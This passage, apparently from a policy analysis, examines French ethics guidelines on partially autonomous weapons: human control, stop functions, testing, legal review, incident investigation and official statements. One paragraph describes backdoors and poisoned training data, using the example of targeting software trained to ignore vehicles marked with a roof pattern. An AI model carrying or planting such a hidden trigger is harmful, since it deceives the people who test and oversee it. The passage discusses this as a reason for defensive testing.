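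Real incidents show both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, six times the illustrative ten seconds, but Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

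The opposite happened in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Simply telling operators to distrust the machine therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### How long people take to react

The best data on reaction times come from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second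 covers about 800 metres in the average time and nearly six kilometres in the longest.

An average is the wrong number for a safety calculation because some drivers take much longer than most. Surroundings also affect how long drivers take. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

A weapon operator would probably take longer than these drivers. The car warns the driver that there is a problem, and braking or steering is a familiar response. A drone that has mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle gives no warning, because its software has detected nothing wrong. The operator must first doubt the classification, then work out what the vehicle is.

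Giving people more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers have time to spare, but worse when the period is unnecessarily long. Drivers may also mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. If a drone alerted its operator to every possible target two minutes in advance, the operator might learn to ignore the alerts.

### What the operator needs to know

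The information that paragraph 132 requires must also let soldiers predict the states the system is trying to reach. The committee was right to be firmer about information than about a deactivation device, because a person who doesn't know what a weapon is about to do will rarely use such a device well.

Prediction is the most demanding part. A map shows where the eight drones are, but the operator also needs to know that one of them is due to attack a particular vehicle in 40 seconds, and to see the image used to select that target. Without this information, the operator is in much the same position as the people who had to rely on memory in the drone-strike simulation. In Appendix 5, the committee therefore asks how much understanding a system must give people, how much mental effort it will demand, and when it must report uncertainty or unexpected events.

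The committee notes in paragraph 86 that machine-learning software finds correlations that may mean nothing to a human, so engineers may be unable to explain why it chose a target. An operator can still check the image, but will find it harder to predict what the software will do next. If the ministry follows paragraph 132, it should reject some software for this reason, even if that software performs well on average.

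How a system presents information matters as well as how much it provides. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away. At 15 metres per second, covering that distance takes just over three seconds. Danger could come from eight positions around the car and from 14 around the drone, at three heights. Participants reported less awareness of the situation and a heavier workload with the drone than with the car.

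A vest that vibrated to show where the danger was improved participants' ratings of their own awareness without increasing their workload, even when the screens were off. Touch could therefore be a good way to alert an operator who is already watching several screens. But such ratings tend to reflect confidence, and nobody in the experiment had to take control. An operator alerted by a vibration would also still have to work out what the danger was, including whether a lorry was carrying civilians.

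### Training from recruits to ministers

Guidelines G21 to G25 call for training, or teaching about the risks, for almost everyone who might make a decision about these weapons. G21 calls for continuous preparation of strategic leaders, theatre commanders, tactical leaders and operators, and G22 for training that keeps pace with the weapons' complexity. G24 extends training to every level of command and operation, starting with initial military training. Under G23 and G25, engineers, researchers, diplomats and political authorities should also learn about the risks.

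Operators need continuous training because a weapon's software changes. The Defence Ethics Committee warned in paragraph 88 that a weapon could acquire new functions before the forces had trained to use them. An operator who learned a drone's limits last year may misjudge them after an update.

The West Point results offer some support for training. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). This is close to what paragraph 131 requires of soldiers, who must understand a system's limits and judge its suggestions correctly. But the study can't prove training was the cause, because the cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds (77 percent correct against the public's 52 percent).

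Experience may make people intervene later. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while experienced supervisors waited until the robot was closer to failure. The study interprets this as good judgement, since people who know a robot can give it time to solve its own problem. But a drone attacking at 28 metres per second travels 140 metres during a five-second wait. Operators therefore need to learn the last safe moment to stop each weapon, as well as how it normally behaves.

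Even a well-practised operator cannot check a target in 1.2 seconds, so a commander who expects attacks that fast must decide where the weapon may fire and move friendly aircraft out of the way before switching it on.

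## Testing, legal review and investigation of incidents

Commanders can set sensible limits for a weapon only if someone has already found out how it behaves. In G12 to G16 and G18 to G20, the Defence Ethics Committee called for this work throughout the weapon's life, from the first statement of need to the inquiry after an accident. For the eight drones at the river crossing, the work would begin years before the mission.

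### Ethical risks in the statement of need

A French weapons programme starts when the armed forces describe what they need. Under G16, the ministry should have a method of analysis ready at that point, designed for the intended level of autonomy. The method combines risk analysis (what could go wrong), functional analysis (what the system must do) and value analysis (what each function is worth compared with its cost).

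In Instruction 1618 of 15 February 2019, the Ministère des Armées had already included functional analysis, value analysis and a legal review in the preparation phase of weapons programmes. The committee proposed adding a risk analysis specific to autonomy that would detail the ethical risk of each function.

Under G12, that analysis should start from French constitutional principles and military ethics. For each function, the committee wants planners to ask, "can this function be legitimately assigned to the machine and on what basis?" The French version uses "puis-je accepter" ("can I accept"), which suggests that a particular person has to answer for the choice.

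Planners might readily let the drones' software choose a route, since a poor route usually only causes a delay. They need a much better reason to let it attack a vehicle. Their conclusions should also affect the drones' specification. For instance, if planners decide that an operator must be able to prevent each attack, they could require the drones to alert the operator to every target thirty seconds before firing.

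The English translation of paragraph 120 could weaken the function-by-function study of a weapon. In the English, this study helps to outline "possible acceptable departures from set principles". The French phrase is "les transgressions éventuelles aux principes", which means possible breaches of the principles and has no word for "acceptable". A planner using the English text might therefore look for breaches to approve rather than breaches to deal with.

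G16 also covers off-the-shelf devices and software, which matters because the buyer has no say in their design. If a commercial drone can't announce its targets, the ministry can pay for a modification, restrict the drone's use or buy something else.

### Legal review before and during service

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, any state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

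When lawyers review a rifle, they can assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. With a partially autonomous drone, part of that decision depends on software, so the lawyers need to know how often and in what surroundings the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle. The same drone might be lawful to use over empty farmland but not in a crowded town. A useful review therefore has to specify the conditions in which the drone may be used, and it needs test results that don't exist when the programme begins.

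France can review a weapon's legality several times. Under Instruction 1618, the review during preparation covers the weapon's rules of use as well as the weapon. According to paragraph 128 of the opinion, France repeats the review as needed during production and operational use. Once the weapon is in service, a new review is due if replacing obsolete parts or introducing innovations in the weapon or its doctrine could call the earlier legal opinion into question.

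The American Predator drone is an example of such a change. It began as a surveillance aircraft, and the United States later armed it with Hellfire missiles. The French rule would require a new review in that case.

The rule works less well for gradual change. Somebody has to decide that a review is needed, and ten small software updates could each look too minor to justify one, though together they might produce a weapon that no lawyer has examined. The committee asked in G15 for review methods suited to autonomy, but it did not propose a threshold for when a new review is required, such as after any retraining of the software that classifies targets.

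The Comité d'éthique de la défense stressed the value of a "complete" legal review whenever a lethal weapon gains decision-making autonomy. The original French, "de bout en bout" (end to end), fits better with the heading of that part of the opinion, which is about legal checks throughout a weapon's life. "Complete" could also describe a single thorough examination before purchase.

In the first recommendation of its 2025 opinion on military artificial intelligence (*Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*), the committee calls for suitable legal checks on artificial intelligence in operations as well as in weapons. These checks could cover some of the decision-support software that the 2021 opinion left out.

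### The questions in Appendix 5

The 2021 opinion ends with sixteen questions for the legal review. Apart from those on cancelling a mission, handling uncertainty and losing contact, they cover these subjects:

| Area | What reviewers should ask |
|---|---|
| Targeting | How will the system's targets be designated? Can it recognise or classify them, and by what criteria? Can it estimate collateral damage? |
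| Opening fire | Should it be able to fire without human intervention, and on people or only on equipment? Is it meant to take over when soldiers are overloaded? When must it exchange information with them? |
| Human factors | How well must it help people understand it? How much mental effort will it demand? What training do the forces plan? |
| Upgrades | Will it include databases, and how will staff update them? Does it use machine learning, and does learning continue during missions? |
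| Reliability | How reliable and resilient is each automated function? Does it need procedures for working with a failed sensor or without a position signal? |

The question about people and equipment may be the most useful. A drone authorised to attack only armoured vehicles can still kill their crews, but it is not authorised to seek out individuals on foot, who are much harder to tell apart from civilians.

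The appendix sets no passing standard for any of its questions, so reviewers who learn that the drones classify 97 percent of vehicles correctly can't use it to decide whether that is good enough. Some of the questions also concern choices that lawyers can't make, such as whether a weapon *should* fire without human intervention. Military and political leaders have to make that decision, preferably in the statement of need.

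### Which functions need the most testing

*Qualification* is the formal demonstration that a system does what its specification requires. The Ministère des Armées promised in its first artificial intelligence strategy, *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), to qualify every operational military system before it entered service. It acknowledged that this would be difficult because military systems work in open and unknown surroundings, and artificial intelligence at the time coped poorly with unfamiliar ones. Civilian companies don't develop software for military radar, sonar or infrared data, so the ministry can't simply reuse their tests.

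Under G13, the ministry should validate autonomous functions technically and operationally, before the weapon enters service and throughout its life. A technical trial might measure how many vehicles the drones classify correctly. Drones that pass it could easily fail an operational trial, which would check whether a captain and a tired operator can use them as the doctrine intends.

Paragraph 140 describes a way to decide where the effort should go. The ministry would consider the impact of each function together with how closely people supervise it. Functions that use artificial intelligence need the most extensive qualification when their potential impact is high and supervision is low. The drones' functions might fall into the grid like this:

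| | Close supervision | Little supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Classifying a vehicle when an operator must approve the attack | Classifying a vehicle and attacking it without approval |
| **Low impact** | Proposing a search pattern for an operator to accept | Choosing a route inside the permitted area |

The same classification software appears in both cells of the top row. If the army qualifies it for drones that require approval and later removes that step, the original tests may no longer be enough, even though the classification code is unchanged.

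Navigation is harder to place. Choosing a route has little impact, but if the drones misjudge their own position, they may not stay within the limits of the mission. Software that works out their position by comparing camera images with a stored map therefore belongs in the top right cell, although it never selects a target.

The ministry could also overestimate how much supervision a function gets. Experiments on overtrust in machines suggest that an operator who approves attacks from a blurred image in five seconds provides little real supervision, and jamming removes even that. It would be safer to rate each function by the least supervision it could have on a permitted mission. If the drones may keep attacking after they lose contact, the ministry should test their targeting as an unsupervised function.

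Paragraph 140 also calls for attention to interpretability, auditability and guaranteed results. The French text uses "contrôlabilité" where the English has "auditability". The French word can mean either that investigators can check afterwards what a system did or that people can influence it as it runs. A ministry that works from the English could miss the second meaning, which bears on stopping a weapon.

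In 2025 the committee recommended that how demanding qualification is should depend on the expected benefits as well as the risks. That is reasonable if it means not wasting months on testing a harmless function, but the army badly wanting a weapon would be a poor reason to test it less.

### What it would take to qualify a stop function

G18 calls for clear qualification processes for critical functions that contain decision-making autonomy, and the grid mainly covers functions that use artificial intelligence. An abort receiver built from ordinary electronics has no decision-making autonomy and uses no artificial intelligence. G17, on keeping human control, includes no test. The receiver would still go through the ministry's usual qualification, but that process checks a system against its specification. If the specification sets no stopping time, the drone can pass without anyone measuring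 how long it takes to stop.

The opinion sets no failure rate, response time or test method for a stop function. A workable requirement for the drones might be that, in at least 99 percent of attempts, no missile leaves a drone more than two seconds after the operator sends the stop order. This could apply at distances up to twenty kilometres and under a stated level of jamming.

Proving this by trials alone takes a long run of successes, as it does under the American rule for space launches. Here, 95 percent confidence requires 299 successes in a row, or 473 trials in total if one order fails. The result applies only to the conditions tested, so 299 successes over open fields are weak evidence that orders would work in a town full of radio interference.

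If the abort order passes through the drone's main software, an update could introduce a fault, and testers may have to repeat many of the trials. A separate receiver that locks the missiles directly avoids much of this retesting, because its test results remain valid as long as nobody changes the receiver or its connections.

The device is also only one part of stopping an attack. Suppose the operator notices 80 percent of mistaken targets in time, the order to stop gets through 95 percent of the time, and the device works 99.9 percent of the time. If these are independent, about 76 percent of mistaken attacks are stopped. A perfect device would raise that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while a better display that helped the operator notice 90 percent of mistakes would raise it to about 85 percent.

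The ministry should test the operator, the link and the device together. In its 2025 opinion, the committee recommends studying how people use artificial intelligence in operations under realistic conditions, including degraded ones. That study would be a good time to run the test.

### Changing the mission and changing the field of employment

Once the drones are in service, G18 lets command change their mission but requires a regulated technical and operational process to change their field of employment (the uses that qualification covers). Suppose the ministry qualified the drones in daylight over open country, against twelve types of vehicle:

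| Change | What changes | Who can approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the rectangle two kilometres north, over similar fields | Mission | Command |
| End the mission at ten instead of noon | Mission | Command |
| Send the drones into a town | Field of employment | Command only after the regulated process |
| Add a thirteenth type of vehicle | Field of employment | Command only after the regulated process |

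The distinction is sensible because a brigade commander may know better than anyone whether the river crossing needs protection, but can't tell from a command post whether the software recognises vehicles between tall buildings. The rule also protects commanders from pressure to try a weapon in surroundings where nobody has tested it.

Learning software blurs the distinction because its abilities can change without anyone deciding to change them. Engineers who retrain the drones to recognise a thirteenth vehicle may make them worse at recognising the other twelve, and can only find out by testing them on those twelve again. If each drone instead learned during the mission, the brigade could end up with eight different versions, none of which the testers had examined. The committee raised this in paragraph 88 as a problem of managing a weapon's configuration, and it is a strong reason for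 the committee's preference for learning between missions.

A system's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. An enemy might adopt new camouflage, or farmers might buy surplus army lorries. The original test results would then be less relevant, even though no software update had triggered a review. The committee's 2025 opinion addresses this by tying each system to defined uses for which the ministry has tested it, and by calling for new checks as systems and uses evolve, with a frequency that depends on what is at stake.

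G18 does not provide a faster procedure for emergencies. In a long war, an army that needs six months to approve a new vehicle type will be tempted to call the change a new mission. The ministry could reduce that temptation by preparing a short set of tests for small updates that covers the stop function, and keeping full requalification for larger ones.

### National control of critical software

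G19 calls for particular attention to French control over the design, production and maintenance of critical functions and software. This is partly for strategic independence, but such control also affects what testers can find out.

Paragraph 95 lists backdoor attacks and poisoned training data among the ways to deceive or take over a weapon. If someone trained the drones' software to ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on its roof, tests on thousands of ordinary images would miss the flaw, because none would include the pattern. Access to the training data and the code would give French engineers a better chance of finding the flaw, and the right to change the code would let them repair it without waiting for a foreign supplier.

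Full national control would be expensive, and it could make French weapons harder to use alongside those of allies. The committee acknowledged both points in 2025. It described control of data as an investment whose price France has to accept, and asked the forces to preserve interoperability as far as possible. The case for paying is strongest for software that selects targets or carries out stop orders, and weaker for software such as route planners.

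G20 concerns the documents that engineers use to specify and qualify artificial intelligence. In the English version, the ministry is to "ensure" that they reflect the state of the art. The French version uses "maintenir" (maintain), which implies that they already existed in 2021. Paragraph 119 likewise refers to principles for specification and qualification. The committee wanted everyone involved in designing and building a weapon to adopt this guidance, but it did not reproduce the guidance or turn it into measurable requirements.

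### Investigating an incident

If one of the drones destroyed a tractor at 7:20 and killed the driver, investigators would need to know whether the framework allowed an attack there, which software version was running and whether the ministry had qualified it. They would also need the image the drone used and a record of what the operator could see. A labelling error would lead them to the people who prepared the training data, and a misleading display would lead them to its designers.

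The committee expected incidents involving partially autonomous weapons to be harder to investigate than those involving weapons that need a decision to open fire, because there is no individual shot that one person approved. The opinion's French heading refers to the "dilution" of responsibility, which suggests that investigators can identify everyone involved but each person's share is small. The English heading uses "blurring", which suggests that investigators can't see who was responsible.

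The French criminal law set out in the opinion's second appendix makes dilution a practical concern. Article 121-3 of the Penal Code sets a higher threshold for negligence for individuals who contributed only indirectly to harm. A court must find that they broke a specific legal duty of care in a manifestly deliberate way, or committed serious misconduct that exposed others to a grave risk they must have known about. An annotator who carelessly mislabelled some photographs of tractors would probably not meet that threshold. Several people could therefore make small mistakes that together killed the driver without any of them committing a crime.

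A manufacturer can also be criminally liable as a company, but Article 121-2 excludes the state. So the committee's principle of human responsibility in all circumstances doesn't guarantee that a court will convict anyone. This makes it more important to assign duties beforehand. EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a 2026 report by master's students at the École de guerre économique in Paris, recommends clarifying the chain of responsibility in doctrine instead of leaving it to judges afterwards. It also suggests looking at insurance for harm that nobody can fairly attribute to an individual.

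Finding the cause of an accident is useful even when there is nobody to prosecute. The English version of paragraph 113 describes the armed forces' ability to deal with accidents and identify their causes as "vital", while the French version uses the weaker "précieuse" (valuable). The committee considered the existing military rules on accidents with weapons and ammunition a robust framework. But those rules can't help much if the weapon keeps no record of what its software did.

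G18 requires qualification to make investigation possible, which implies a record, but the committee did not specify its contents. The EGE students recommend making the decisions of every partially autonomous weapon traceable, so that investigators can reconstruct them. For the drones, a good record would include the software version, the mission framework, the images behind each classification, and the time of every order sent and received. Without those times, investigators couldn't tell whether an operator ordered a stop too late or the drone failed to carry out the order.

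Some weapons destroy the evidence that investigators would need. A loitering munition explodes when it attacks, and a drone that self-destructs after losing contact can destroy its recorder. Transmitting data during the flight preserves it only while the link works, and a drone operating under radio silence transmits nothing. Buyers therefore need to consider the recorder and the stop device together, because a device that ends a dangerous flight may also destroy the best evidence of why it became dangerous.

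Under G14, the forces should pass on experience with these weapons to all operational circles and to the technical and legal authorities. This should include attacks that people stopped in time. An operator who stops a drone from attacking a tractor has found the same fault that a fatal accident would have revealed, and the incident also provides a real measurement of how long a stop order takes. The committee's 2025 opinion adds that operators need to understand why such reports matter.

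Engineers must then be able to act on the reports. The procurement agency's circular of 20 December 2024 on technical authority includes a section on systems already in use, so the agency's role continues after delivery. If the agency learns that the drones confuse tractors with armoured vehicles, it can have the software corrected and tested again. Lawyers who receive the same report can reconsider whether the drones should fly over farmland until the software is fixed.

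## What the ministry adopted at home

The ministry quickly adopted the committee's rejection of fully autonomous weapons, and French officials still sort weapons into the committee's two classes. They have said much less about the conditions for accepting partially autonomous weapons, and their public statements include no requirement that anyone be able to stop one.

### The reaction in 2021

In its first reaction to the opinion, the ministry condemned any wish to develop, use or export fully autonomous weapons. ActuIA, a French news site on artificial intelligence, quotes the ministry's description of these weapons as systems that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the framework first set for them.

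The government had already renounced the use of such weapons, as the Comité d'éthique de la défense noted in its opinion. The ministry extended this commitment to their development and export, accepting most of principle P3. This extension is the clearest sign that the committee's advice changed the ministry's position.

The ministry's definition included only the ability to change rules and left out the committee's condition about situation assessment. Taken literally, the ministry's refusal would also cover a weapon that can rewrite its targeting rules after a commander has assessed the situation, though the ministry was probably just summarising.

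The ministry promised that Parly would comment on the opinion on partially autonomous weapons once her departments had studied it carefully. She left office in May 2022, and no such comments appear to be public, nor does any instruction that puts the 25 guidelines into effect. An unpublished instruction could exist, because the minister doesn't have to answer the committee in public. But when the ministry gave parliament a list in March 2026 of what France had done about military artificial intelligence, it included the 2021 opinion but no response to it.

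Parly had responded differently to the committee's first opinion, on enhanced soldiers. In a 2020 speech published by the Ministère des Armées, she picked out recommendations that "guideront notre action" (will guide our action). She said France was not rejecting the enhanced soldier, but "invasive" changes were not on the forces' agenda. Anyone could later check a programme against that speech, which is much harder to do for autonomous weapons because the ministry has not said publicly which guidelines it accepts. France's paper for the Geneva talks of September 2021 may be the closest to an official reply, but its readers were other governments, not French commanders and engineers.

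### What ministers have told parliament

In November 2022 Caroline Colombier, a French deputy, submitted a written parliamentary question about France's ethical position on "suicide drones". The armed forces minister had said his ministry was evaluating the American Switchblade, a small drone that crashes into its target and explodes.

The ministry replied on 21 February 2023, in the Assemblée nationale's *Position de la France sur les drones « suicide »*. It called suicide drones "munitions téléopérées" (remotely operated munitions) and said that the military operator still decides on the strike, within a chain of command that sets objectives and rules of engagement. It contrasted them with lethal autonomous weapons, which the human no longer controls and so no longer decides when to strike with.

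This is a firm commitment, but it concerns a kind of weapon that the 2021 opinion leaves out. The ministry described munitions whose operator decides on each strike and weapons that nobody controls, but not the partially autonomous weapons in between, which were the committee's main subject.

The foreign ministry mentioned partially autonomous weapons on 10 December 2024 in its answer to the deputy Arnaud Le Gall, in the Assemblée nationale's *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*. It described them as weapons with autonomy in their critical functions and said that states should ensure their development and use complied with humanitarian law. It said France's own strategy for military artificial intelligence rested on respect for international law, the responsibility of human command, and "appropriate" human control over weapons.

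Parly had named the same principles in 2019, except that she called for "sufficient" rather than "appropriate" human control. Neither word comes with a test for how much control is required, but "sufficient" suggests a minimum, while "appropriate" could justify very little control if circumstances seemed to call for it.

The armed forces ministry said on 3 March 2026, in the Assemblée nationale's *Risques liés à l'usage de l'IA dans les systèmes militaires*, that France favours banning fully autonomous systems and regulating the development and use of partially autonomous ones. It said nobody could guarantee that fully autonomous systems would be compatible with international law.

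The two ministries have used the committee's labels but departed from its definition. These differences matter for the loitering munition that searches a ten-kilometre square for rocket launchers.

| Statement | Weapons that France refuses | Does this cover the searching munition? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces ministry, 2021 | Those that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the initial framework | No, as long as its software can't enlarge the square or the target list |
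| Armed forces ministry, February 2023 | Those that no human controls, so that no human decides on the strike | Probably, because no operator decides to strike the particular launcher |
| Foreign ministry, December 2024 | Those that operate outside any form of human control | No, because command sets the area and the type of target |
| Armed forces ministry, March 2026 | Fully autonomous ones, whose compatibility with international law nobody could guarantee | Unclear, because the ministry didn't define "fully autonomous" |

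A strict reading of the February 2023 wording would rule out much of what the committee accepted. The ministry probably didn't intend that, since it was answering a question about munitions with an operator. But a deputy relying on that answer could reasonably but wrongly believe that France had promised to keep a person behind every strike.

The ministries did not mention an emergency stop, a recall order or what a weapon should do after losing contact in any of the three answers. The answers are short, and no deputy had asked about these subjects directly. But in the question that led to the 2026 answer, the deputy Michèle Tabarot had listed malfunctions, unreliable systems and cyberattacks among the dangers. If the ministry regarded a stop function as essential to regulating partially autonomous weapons, that answer would have been a natural place to say so.

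### The military programming law

The military programming law for 2024 to 2030 sets budgets and priorities for the armed forces. While the bill was before parliament, two Green deputies, Chatelain and Bayou (2023), proposed in *Amendement n° DN549* to add a sentence to its annexed report. Under this addition, new drone capabilities would have had a level of autonomy "dans lequel une tutelle humaine est toujours présente" (in which human oversight is always present).

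The deputies wanted to make sure that France would not acquire fully autonomous weapons, but the word "always" in their amendment would arguably also have ruled out a drone that completes its mission after losing contact, because nobody oversees it during that time. The committee could accept such a drone. The sponsors withdrew the amendment, and the published text doesn't record why.

Another attempt to strengthen the wording on human involvement came in July 2026, in the debate on a resolution in favour of a treaty. *Amendement n° AE10* (Lecoq, 2026) proposed replacing a reference to a human user with "humaine significative" (meaningful human), to give human judgement a larger role in decisions to engage a target. Lecoq did not move this amendment or the one on partially autonomous weapons. A resolution would not have bound the ministry anyway.

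*La guerre des drones* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), a report by three senators, puts the law's original allocation for drones at 5 billion euros, or 1.25 percent of its total. Nearly 90 percent of that was for a few large programmes, including a European long-endurance drone and a combat drone. The ministry used only 28 percent of the planned money between 2024 and 2026. An update to the law then raised the allocation to 8.4 billion euros.

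The report annexed to the update also lists the Pendragon robot unit in its table of military capabilities, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. Pendragon is therefore part of France's military planning as well as its research, which makes it more important to know how people will control it.

### Doctrine and the defence AI agency

The Defence Ethics Committee's guidelines would affect officers most directly through doctrine, the subject of guideline G10. In 2022 the ministry issued a manual on the law of military operations, which covers the main rules on the use of force. The ministry's instruction of 18 January 2024 defines its artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, which the committee says is meant to accelerate the use of AI in defence.

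Neither text deals specifically with partially autonomous weapons, and outsiders are still asking for a doctrine that does. In their 2026 report, the EGE students recommended that France formalise a doctrine of "autonomie maîtrisée" (controlled autonomy) for land combat robots. The doctrine would guarantee meaningful human control over the decision to fire, and programmes such as Pendragon, Vulcain and Centurio would have to incorporate its requirements from the design stage.

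*Le rôle déterminant de l'IA dans les systèmes de drones militaires*, an infographic from the French think tank FMES, gives the principle as a slogan, "as many autonomous systems as possible, as many humans as necessary", with human decisions taking priority. An officer planning a mission still needs to know how many humans are necessary and what they must be able to do. FMES also lists the army's aims for 2030, including non-lethal robots to open routes and escort supply convoys. Under a 2024 agreement called DROIDE, the procurement agency and the manufacturers KNDS and Safran are exploring technology for land robots that could enter service between 2030 and 2035.

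The ministry's main new institution is AMIAD, the defence artificial intelligence agency it created on 1 May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, described its work to deputies in January 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). The agency answers to the minister. It had 105 people at Bruz in Brittany at the start of 2025 and was aiming for 300 experts in 2026. It builds some software itself and works with companies such as Mistral AI on the rest. Many weapons programmes remain with the procurement agency.

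Rondepierre said that AMIAD works with the ethics committee, which had visited the agency, and provides the technical means to apply the ministry's ethical rules, which others write. He also said that nobody in the ministry would agree to use a tool that command had not mastered.

His remarks on jamming are more informative than the written answers. He said jamming in Ukraine is almost permanent, so France's aerial drones will need autonomy. A commander can approve a strike just before it happens or give the machine clear orders beforehand about when it may fire. If jamming cuts the link just before the strike, nobody can approve it, so command must have set the employment framework and the system's behaviour in advance.

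This is close to the doctrine centre's rule that a weapon without contact must keep to the last mission framework it was given. It also suggests that the agency accepts drones that nobody can recall at the decisive moment, at least in some missions. Rondepierre did not say how long such orders should remain valid or when a drone should hold its fire instead.

He said that giving commanders the means to exercise their responsibility was an absolute imperative, but that no regulation required it. Commanders have strong reasons to want such means because they answer for what happens. But without a written rule, a programme that is late or over budget is free to drop an abort receiver.

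Rondepierre was less convincing when he said that engineers know exactly what effects their systems will have and can explain them. Engineers can know how they trained a classifier and still be surprised when it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

He also told deputies that, if they asked about a particular system, he could show them evidence of how the agency had applied the ethical approach. Parliament should accept this offer, and could ask what a Pendragon drone does after losing contact and how late an operator can cancel its attack.

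### The committee's later opinions

In its April 2022 opinion on soldiers' digital equipment, the Comité d'éthique de la défense treated digital technology as an ethical asset in principle, because it can make decisions more relevant and actions more precise. But the committee also thought the technology raised new questions about how soldiers make decisions, who is responsible and how well people master their tools.

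The January 2025 opinion on artificial intelligence, with nine principles and twelve recommendations, bears more directly on stopping. On human control, it compares with the 2021 opinion as follows:

| Subject | 2021 opinion | 2025 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans are responsible in all circumstances | The same |
| Situation assessment | Command may not give it up | Human decisions remain subordinate to it, and depend on whether the environment is hostile |
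| Degree of automation | Command sets the degree of control for each type of equipment and context | The technology should, where appropriate, let command and its delegates vary the automation of certain functions |
| Intervention | Mechanisms guarantee human control, including emergency deactivation if appropriate | Training helps soldiers notice when a function is failing and take back control |
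| Disagreement with the machine | Soldiers must judge the system's suggestions correctly | Soldiers may decide differently from the machine, and their doubts are legitimate |

The later opinion, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, comes closest to a stop function in Recommendation 7, on taking back control. The French text uses "reprendre la main" (take back control), while the official English has only "requires human intervention". The French is closer to stopping an attack, because human intervention could mean checking a result or restarting a program.

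But recommendation 7 is about training people, unlike G17 in the 2021 opinion, which is about equipping weapons. An operator who correctly recognises when to take back control still needs a device that works. None of the Defence Ethics Committee's twelve recommendations is for such a device or covers a weapon that loses contact. The closest the committee comes is a question about robustness in paragraph 47, on whether a system that fails switches to a degraded mode and then recovers.

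The committee's defence of doubt is a real improvement. In paragraph 68, it calls doubt legitimate when a soldier's intuition conflicts with a system's result. The committee also says that commanders who have doubts should check whenever possible. An operator who calls off an attack because something in the image looks wrong could cite paragraph 68, even if the software turns out to have been right.

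The committee also wanted more automation in situations where commanders would find it hardest to question a machine's suggestions. It asked for tools reliable enough to propose "instinctive solutions" when a commander is overloaded (paragraph 57), and it wanted to allow automation of certain tasks during saturation attacks and high-intensity combat (paragraph 58). Training may help overloaded commanders question these suggestions, but limits set before the attack would probably help more.

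Pêcheur, the committee's chairman, made a similar argument to deputies in December 2025. The deputy José Gonzalez had asked whether soldiers would still have time to doubt or check the output of artificial intelligence, and whether the committee had identified red lines. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), Pêcheur replied that systems must remain strictly subordinate to command's assessment, with a duty to report, and that, like autonomous weapons, they must never go beyond the framework people programmed them for. He said human responsibility does not take the form of a simple "bouton rouge" (red button), because the pace of operations would not always allow it.

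Pêcheur is right about close-in ship defence, but "not always" leaves many slower missions in which a red button would be useful. A report after a mistaken attack can prevent another but comes too late to stop the first. Pêcheur did not reject stop devices, and G17 still stands, but his answer shows that he, as the committee's chairman, puts more weight on limits set beforehand than on a person's ability to interrupt an attack.

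The committee has not updated the 2021 opinion in the way G1 asked. By December 2025 it had delivered seven opinions, all of them public, and none replaced the one on autonomous weapons. The 2025 opinion cites it but does not go back over its guidelines. (The preamble correctly dates the earlier opinion to 29 April 2021, while two footnotes give 6 January 2021. They refer to the same subject and paragraphs, so readers need not look for a separate version.)

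Pêcheur said the next opinion would be about high-intensity combat. It could be a good opportunity to settle what a weapon should do under heavy jamming. It might also lead to looser rules, since he called for a "realistic" approach to the law of armed conflict that reconciles its basic principles with the needs of operations.

### Remotely operated munitions and missiles

The policy is easiest to test on France's small attack drones, because the ministry has said the most about them. In May 2022 its innovation agency invited companies to propose cheap remotely operated munitions that any kind of operator could use easily, under two projects, Colibri and Larinae. The senators' report lists other French drone and munition projects, including Damocles, by KNDS and Delair, and Chorus, by Turgis & Gaillard and Renault.

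The ministry promised that an operator would decide on each strike, but this does not guarantee that the operator can cancel one. In its 2023 answer, the ministry did not say how late the operator can cancel or what the munition does if a jammer cuts the link during its dive. Manufacturers may well provide an abort function, but the ministry did not publicly require one. Cost could also be an obstacle, because an independent receiver with its own battery adds little to the price of a large drone but a good deal to that of a munition meant to be cheap.

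Jamming could also weaken the promise. Le Gleut and colleagues describe parts of the Ukrainian front where jamming blocks almost all radio and satellite navigation, so drones must act with more and more autonomy. French engineers might respond by letting a munition find and attack its target when the link fails. The munition would then be partially autonomous for part of its flight, and the ministry's 2023 description would no longer be accurate.

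The senators say that partially autonomous weapons already exist, and give fire-and-forget missiles as their example. Once launched, such a missile can't be redirected or given another target. Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can recall. But a person normally chooses the target, and the missile usually arrives soon afterwards, so accepting such missiles is a weak reason to accept a drone that searches for hours.

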